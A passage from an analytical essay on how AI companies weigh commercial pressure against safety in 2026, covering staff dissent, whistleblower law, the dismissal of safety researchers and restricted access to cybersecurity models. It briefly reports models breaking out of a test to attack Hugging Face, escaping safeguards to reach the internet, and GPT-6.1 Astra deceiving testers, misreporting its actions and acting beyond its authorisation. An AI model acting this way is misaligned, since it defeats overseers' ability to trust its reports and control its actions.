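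Altman also gave a reason for allowing erotica that had nothing to do with revenue, that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. Heath's value of liberty supports that reason. Written erotica is also different from an animated companion, so competition may not have changed his mind within those two months. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, wrote in The New York Times that before allowing erotica, the company should publish evidence that it had reduced the mental health risks. He said OpenAI had kept erotica off its products since 2021, partly because some users became intensely attached to chatbots.

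OpenAI missed the December date and later postponed the feature again. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the company's outside advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and that its system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff and investors.

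The people who raised concerns about the feature seem to have had some effect, though it took months and they had help. Some investors reportedly thought the feature would risk OpenAI's reputation for little gain. Commercial pressure may therefore have encouraged the company to announce the feature and later to drop it.

### Two warnings about testing

The clearest report of executives overruling staff is *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, late September 2026). According to the article, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they thought the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke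 out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

The reporters saw the messages, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the employees' memories. The executives also gave the release date as their reason, which makes it harder to explain the decision as a disagreement about the size of the risk. Other employees and outside researchers described a similar pattern. According to the version of the article in DT Next, the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's head of security at first called Hacktron's methods "pretty sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

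OpenAI said that it takes such reports seriously, has internal channels for them, and was slowing some of its work to improve security. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and it is not known how many other warnings the executives received and acted on. People who lose an argument have more reason to contact a journalist than those who win, so even a careful reporter will hear mostly from them.

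### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, just before that report appeared, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose its actions.

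Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it would carry on without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

This is evidence that safety findings can stop a launch at OpenAI. The company gave up a planned product shortly before its developer conference, where it usually presents something new. Staff had found the problem before release and could describe it precisely, which the testers of the GPT-4o update could not.

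But Jain's trade-off was between two qualities of the product, and both matter to customers. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to open other systems or misreport what it changed. A company interested only in profit might have withheld this model too, for fear of losing customers or being sued.

The delay may also have cost OpenAI less than it appears. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. It also planned to keep improving the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could still recover some of what it had spent. A company with one product and little cash would have found the same decision much harder.

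### Restraint when nobody is watching

Many people were watching OpenAI when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Days earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got around new safeguards and reached the internet. President Trump was due to meet AI executives the next day. Another incident soon after a launch would have been unusually damaging, so fear of embarrassment could explain the decision as well as concern for users.

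Hospital inspections offer a rough idea of how much scrutiny matters. Inspectors from the main American accreditation body visit without notice and stay for about a week. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted in the weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals. Among patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% of the others. At major teaching hospitals, the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. Staff apparently took more care when inspectors were present, but their performance mostly stayed the same.

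That result is some evidence that behaviour under scrutiny reveals something about behaviour without it. The comparison is limited, because nurses and doctors follow well-established routines thousands of times a year, while an AI company makes few major launch decisions and has less settled procedures. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is best treated as a favourable example of what OpenAI will do, and it doesn't show how the company would handle a subtler fault under less scrutiny.

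Decisions made before the public was paying attention are more informative about the effect of commercial pressure. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. The company says this was partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a large lead with consumers. Anthropic's restraint was expensive, and few people outside the field would have noticed if it had launched. But the explanation comes from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for caution, and the company also wanted more time for testing.

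Google's case is closer to a before-and-after comparison. By 2021 it had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA but hadn't opened it to the general public, partly because of its faults. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot Bard, built on LaMDA, to the public in March. Bloomberg then reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and that a senior manager had overruled her team's assessment that it wasn't ready. She said the decision hadn't been hers alone.

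Competition plausibly changed Google's decision, since its reluctance faded within months of a rival's success. But Google could also have learned from ChatGPT that millions of people would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. Updating a risk estimate on such evidence is reasonable, but to outsiders it looks very similar to lowering one's standards.

### Whether only profit-maximisers survive

Some critics think the beliefs of any one company's staff make little difference. Developers of the most capable models need enormous sums from investors and suppliers of computing power, who want a return. These critics argue that if a company puts safety ahead of profit, its backers will support a rival and the company will fall behind. They conclude that competition will eventually leave only companies that maximise profit, regardless of the commitments in their charters.

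The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition can favour profitable companies even if nobody in them knows how to maximise profit. He also pointed out that a company needs to make some profit to survive, but not as much as it could. How cautious a developer can be therefore depends on how close it is to failure. Several leading developers have rich parent companies or have raised far more money than one delayed launch would cost.

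Anthropic's history supports both sides. The company replaced its general promise to pause with narrower ones and cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason, as the critics would predict. But it also refused two of the Pentagon's demands when it risked losing government business, and nine months later investors bought its shares even though the founders kept control. The investors may have expected Anthropic's caution to be profitable, since many business customers want a supplier they can trust.

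The critics' claim that commercial pressure drives these decisions is hard to test because it can explain opposite choices. A profit-maximising company might rush out a chatbot that users love and withhold an agent that exceeds its instructions. It might announce erotica to attract users, then drop it to reassure investors. A better test would be a decision that cost the company a lot, brought it no obvious benefit in reputation or sales, and prevented harm mainly to people who weren't its customers. Of these cases, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 comes closest, but the company did not yet have much revenue to lose or a public rival to catch.

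The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that competition increases what a company loses by being cautious. Staff therefore have less freedom to choose caution when a rival is close and the company needs money. They have the most freedom when a fault would also drive away customers, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. They have much less when users like the fault and other people bear the harm, as in the expected-harm example and when a chatbot turns a man against his friends.

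## Whether staff can act on their own judgement

An employee who thinks a launch is wrong can try to change the decision or leave the company. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how customers, members and employees respond when an organisation gets worse. He described loyalty as an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain first. He thought voice worked best when people could leave but hadn't yet, because managers have little to fear from someone who can't leave.

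Resignations can also deprive an organisation of its best critics, because the people who care most about quality often leave first. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures from OpenAI by people known for their concerns about safety. The company had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks. Only three of the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of safety research grants still worked at OpenAI, excluding administrative and communications staff.

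### Seven options and their costs

| What the employee does | Main cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argues with colleagues and managers | A reputation for being difficult | Greatest before the company commits to a launch date |
| Records dissent in writing | Usually small | Rarely changes the decision, but leaves evidence for directors or a court |
| Refuses to work on the launch | Possible dismissal | Delays the launch if few others can do the work |
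| Goes to the board | The chief executive's trust | Can stop the launch if directors have the power and the time |
| Goes to a regulator | Possible dismissal, with legal protection only on some subjects | Depends on the regulator's powers over the decision |
| Goes public | Possible dismissal, or a lawsuit over confidentiality | Puts pressure on the company, especially if there is evidence |
| Resigns | Salary, unvested shares and access to information | Draws attention if the person is well known, but removes a critic |

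Losing unvested shares can be the largest of these costs. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or are earned, in stages, typically over four years. Someone with a grant worth $4 million who resigned after 18 months would keep $1.5 million and lose $2.5 million.

OpenAI used to put departing employees' vested shares at risk as well, if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

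Companies have good reasons for confidentiality, since a rival or a hostile government could use a stolen model design. An employee can usually warn that a launch is unsafe without revealing a secret, but outsiders may not believe the warning without seeing evidence that the employee has agreed to keep confidential.

Written dissent is safer but often has little effect. In 2016, 51 officials used the US State Department's formal dissent channel, which dates from 1971, to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Barack Obama kept his policy. Refusing to do the work can have more effect. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had refused to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and that managers had postponed it. But four years later Google won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract. Engineering codes sometimes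 require refusal, though an employer with enough time can usually find someone else to do the work.

Staff who keep arguing may also become less effective. Hirschman described officials who doubted the Vietnam War under President Lyndon Johnson. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters, which let everyone feel that the government had heard both sides and made the objections easy to predict and discount. The doubters stayed partly because they hoped to prevent something worse. Hirschman noticed that this reason for staying becomes stronger as a policy becomes more dangerous, so it can excuse going along with almost anything. A safety researcher who believes her company might cause a catastrophe can use the same reasoning to stay through repeated bad launches.

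### How companies shape what managers think is right

All of these options are for an employee who has already decided the launch is wrong. In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall studied how corporate life affects that judgement, drawing on several years of interviews with managers at large American corporations. He found that their careers depended heavily on their bosses' goodwill and on shifting alliances, so they learned to watch for what their superiors wanted. A former vice president told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

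Jackall describes an accountant, whom he calls Brady, who found irregularities in his company's finances, tried to report them and lost his job. Other managers who discussed the case with Jackall mostly saw it as a practical failure. They thought Brady had broken the rules of corporate life by going around his superiors, and should have known better.

A similar habit could develop at an AI company without anyone ordering it. A tester might warn that an update could hurt lonely people and get no response, then find that managers listen when she calls the same fault a legal risk. After a few years, she may stop noticing faults that carry no legal risk, and a right to object would then do little good.

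But Jackall's managers worked in older industries in the early 1980s, and many had few other job options. AI researchers are in demand and often criticise their employers openly. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company later dismissed him. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes his post.

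### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, also thought the main problem was culture. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports his view that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without enough care, and that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. In passages quoted by thezvi, he asks AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague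 with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. Before companies build much more capable systems, he also wants new scientific work to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is observing them.

The person who led the drafting of OpenAI's rules thus thought that a company needed more than rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff judge whether safeguards sufficiently reduce a risk, and people used to fixing problems after a launch may accept less evidence than people who have investigated plane crashes.

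OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared. That decision is some evidence against Robinson, but he was criticising everyday practice. A company can stop one bad launch and still prepare most of its launches too quickly.

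Some people at OpenAI partly agreed with him. Joshua Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", because practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a great success and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through gradual release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, replied that releasing a product with known faults doesn't help a company learn anything faster. His point also applies to the flattering update in the invented case. Its testers already know about the fault, so a general release would harm people just to show the company how common it is, which a smaller trial could also show.

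Robinson's comparison with aviation has a weakness. Industries like aviation learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out. They can still teach AI companies about backup systems and careful planning, but they have no established method for making an AI system trustworthy.

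According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson felt he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought for a change in thinking, which Hirschman calls "voice", but found this next to impossible at the company's pace. By leaving, he reached a far larger audience and drew a public concession from Achiam. OpenAI lost the person who oversaw its safety reports, as Hirschman's theory would predict.

People also resign over ordinary commercial decisions. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February because the company introduced advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig worried that the company would abandon those promises once it depended on the revenue. No danger threshold covers advertising, so she had little to appeal to inside the company except her colleagues' judgement.

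### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company on safety. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and had discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had called for slower AI development.

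OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company's security team asked to see the researchers' personal phones. It found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR with the investigation. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

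OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers broke policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company also claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers described.

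The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

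Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

The public evidence doesn't establish what information the researchers supposedly mishandled, who received it, or whether their views on safety influenced the decision. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. Disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained, although Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's concern about model designs is a common one. Anthropic, for example, gave METR's staff access similar to its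 own employees' but excluded model designs because of the risk of leaks.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employer can find a real breach and punish it more severely when the employee is a nuisance. The best test would be to compare these dismissals with OpenAI's treatment of less critical staff who broke the same rules. Twenty House Democrats asked the company on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired others for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

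The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who don't know which action got a colleague dismissed will tend to avoid anything similar, including permitted conversations with auditors. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, though none of them has confirmed this publicly. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and its staff, and OpenAI could write them without revisiting the dismissals.

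### What whistleblower law protects

In most of the United States, a private employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including disagreement about a launch. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but most state whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, so they offer little help to someone who objects to a lawful release.

California's SB 53 goes somewhat further. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer of the most capable models may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act, such as the company breaking its own published framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but it can come from a lawful decision.

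The protection is narrow in other ways. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, a threshold that Tech Policy Press criticised as too high and too hard to prove. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who qualifies. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

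To be protected under SB 53, the employee must also report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so this part of the law would not have protected Korbak even if he had warned METR about a catastrophic danger. The law also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

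A tester in the invented case would have almost no protection. The update may turn a man against his friends, but it won't injure 50 people in a single incident, so SB 53 would not stop the company from firing her if she took her worry to the attorney general, or even to her own manager. The law would not have protected Hitzig's objection to advertising either.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would lower the threshold for protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it was still pending on 5 November. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could allow the theft of AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger,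 even if that danger is not catastrophic.

Federal employees already have a similar standard, and one case shows how it can protect criticism of a lawful decision. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers and that safety on a parkway had suffered. Her department dismissed her. In 2010, a federal appeals court said that a danger's likelihood, timing and seriousness all affect whether the law protects a report of it. Chambers got her job back in 2011, more than seven years after the interview.

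Even under that standard, the tester would have a weak case, because she can't say how often the fault occurs or how much harm it does. If she had investigated and found that the chatbot encouraged many suicidal users, her case would be much stronger. A law of this kind therefore helps most when staff could investigate before speaking out.

An employee dismissed after raising a protected concern still has to connect the concern to the dismissal. Under SB 53, if she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and she can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. Where no such law applies, the reason for a dismissal can remain disputed indefinitely. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky launch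 and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### Speaking together

A company can dismiss a single critic more easily than a large group. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, so that safety research could catch up. Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of the staff at those companies. Those who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since some may have feared for their jobs and others may have preferred a different remedy.

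Wang described the letter as a request to the US government to pace AI development, so it was closer to the view that outsiders should control the decision than to a demand for staff power. In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. The letter may have made that easier, since they could see that many of their own employees wanted it. But the endorsements also followed METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, so nobody can tell how much the letter contributed.

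Google's staff had a clearer success in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Staff can change a decision by protesting together, but the change may last only as long as they keep up the pressure.

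*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, suggests that disagreement inside the companies is now wide. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, who told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some sources think researchers can solve the problem, while others would keep the models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Researchers who knew the implications of a release said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and employees at several companies thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

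OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. Anthropic said it had, for example, delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear from the article how many hold each opinion or what share of staff they represent. But there are two dozen of them, so the debate probably extends beyond a few disappointed employees, and neither company denied that it was taking place. Anthropic also raised a real problem with keeping models internal, which is that its own staff would keep using them while fewer outsiders could see what went wrong.

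### Whether insiders should have a veto

Staff who disagree have so little protection that some might want the power to block a launch. But users didn't elect them and can't remove them. A safety team with a veto could hold back a useful medical tool because its members disliked a small risk, or block a lawful customer because they disliked its politics. Friedman's complaint about executives who spend other people's money on their own causes would also apply to these employees.

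OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees' collective power can work against oversight. After the board dismissed Altman, about 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them, and the staff prevailed even though the board had legal authority over the company. Many signatories probably thought the board had acted badly, since it had explained very little. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation.

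Giving many people an individual veto also raises the chance that someone blocks a safe update by mistake. Suppose 20 people can each block an update, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a safe update for a dangerous one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the most extreme judgement tends to decide for everyone.

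Requiring three people to object would reduce the chance of wrongly blocking the update to about 8%. If an update were dangerous and each person had a 30% chance of noticing, at least three would still object about 96% of the time. These figures are too favourable for a real company, because colleagues share training, information and friends, and so tend to make the same mistakes. A threshold could also fail when only one person has the expertise to see the fault.

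The rule suggested for the flattering update avoids much of this trouble. Under that rule, an objection suspends a launch for up to ten days while an outside reviewer decides. The company could require three objections before suspending a launch. It could also compare objectors' earlier warnings with what happened after each launch, and require those who raised too many false alarms to explain themselves. It should publish this comparison for both objectors and executives, since executives can be just as wrong when they approve a launch.

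## Whether customers and users are treated impartially

A company can release a model to some organisations and refuse it to others, and those it refuses take no part in the decision. The restricted cybersecurity models of 2026 are a hard test of whether staff choose impartially, because many organisations wanted access, places were scarce, and the US government had its own views about who should get them.

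### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the makers didn't know about, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Attackers could exploit such flaws, so Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair them before other developers released similar models.

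Anthropic named 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", but its announcement didn't name them. That description fits the programme's purpose, but also thousands of organisations that Anthropic left out, and the company didn't explain how it had chosen among them. Only people who maintain open-source software had a published way to apply.

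Other organisations had to ask Anthropic for access privately. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for it. Lobbying helps applicants who already know someone at the company, and a small water utility probably doesn't know anyone there.

Anthropic explained its second round better. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. A successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access. An organisation that wasn't chosen could at least compare itself with these figures,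 but they don't explain why Anthropic chose these partners over similar organisations. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so it was admitting far less than 1% of them.

In October, Anthropic opened a general application system with three tiers under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access allows high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks.

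Anthropic lists the evidence it wants for each access tier. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been in business for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. This is much fairer than lobbying, because the firm knows in advance what it has to prove. Experts who work alone still can't qualify, however skilled they are, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

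Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though it says Red Team applications are taking longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic's guidance describes no appeal to a different decision-maker. Anthropic can also withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

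The new system is generous to earlier partners. Anthropic announced that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the top tier. Yet it tells new applicants in its guidance that running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify for that tier, and that most such organisations don't need it. A power company that joined in June may therefore have access that a similar company can't get in December. Anthropic might have a good reason, such as to avoid interrupting repairs that members have already begun, but it didn't give one in the announcement.

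### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI began with a similar restriction. In May 2026, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder. The model refuses far fewer security requests. By November, OpenAI had two tiers of access in a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue makes some of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive work. Daybreak Red does the same for more models and adds models OpenAI built for cybersecurity.

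OpenAI lists four factors in its decisions: checks on the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. It doesn't explain how it weighs them. The last factor could favour a famous security company over a hospital that only wants to protect its patients' records. Security companies that want to build OpenAI's models into their products use a separate form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit.

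OpenAI is clearer about money. It tells applicants that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. A large contract might still improve an applicant's chances.

Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they have a paid account and a physical security key. They can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals may have it "as an exception". An exception that nobody can apply for is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike. OpenAI may have made exceptions for researchers it already trusted, but an equally trustworthy researcher it doesn't know has no way to get the same treatment.

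### The government's list

The US government influenced these choices before it had any formal process. In April, it objected when Anthropic proposed to admit about 70 more companies to Glasswing. Officials had security concerns and feared that more users would leave too little computing capacity for the government's own use of the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

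On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's models. These were Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. According to Techzine, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to separate American users from foreign ones.

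In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the method and found that it exposed only a few minor, known flaws.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. The Indian Express reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, including many of the country's largest companies, and cited a source who said many already belonged to Project Glasswing. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In a letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to trusted companies. But DW pointed out that the administration did not reveal how it had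 vetted the organisations or on what grounds. The same day, OpenAI said that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their details with the authorities.

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organisation, objected that "no one knows how these companies are picked". He thought the arrangement gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law. Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety tests but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

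Altman has an interest in OpenAI picking its own customers, and Coleman could have made the same complaint about the 40 unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April. Still, a government's secret list does more harm than a company's. A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, but in late June the government was restricting both companies' newest models.

### The same questions for company and government

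The standards for impartial officials apply to both sides here: relevant criteria, published reasons, consistency, no conflicts of interest and a chance of review.

The government's clearest criterion was nationality. Nationality is relevant if the aim is to keep a model away from foreign spies, but less relevant to repairing software that many countries share, because a flaw in a program maintained in Germany also exposes the American hospitals that use it. Anthropic had already admitted partners from more than 15 countries. On 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls, the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commission was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

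Anthropic described its partners only in general terms in April, and the government did the same in June, so a rejected organisation could learn almost nothing about why it was turned down. Anthropic has since improved by publishing a list of what applicants must show. The government has not published a comparable list.

It is also doubtful that the government treated similar models alike. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws as Fable 5 without anyone bypassing a safeguard. If so, the government stopped one product and left an equivalent one on sale. But Anthropic was defending its own model, and officials may have worried about what more skilled users could do with the method.

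Both Anthropic and the government had conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, four of Anthropic's 11 named partners, had invested in the company or agreed to do so. Participants would also have to pay once they had used up a pool of free credits worth up to $100 million, so Anthropic was choosing future customers as well as defenders. An impartial committee would probably have picked these four companies too, because much of the world's software runs on their products, so the conflicts don't prove favouritism. The government was using the model itself when it objected to new users in April, and it was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's demands.

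A court can in principle review the government's decisions. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, one court permanently blocked a measure against the company and another upheld a second measure. Export controls are harder to challenge because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control law from the ordinary review that the Supreme Court applied in its ruling on airbags. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

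An organisation that a developer refuses to serve has even less to rely on, because it usually has no right to the product. European law gives it little help. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act does too little to ensure that the benefits of AI agents are distributed fairly.

### Who decides now

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June but can impose them again. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was taking further control through a new programme called Gold Eagle. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, developers would need government approval before including a partner in a new model's launch. A White House official denied this and said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

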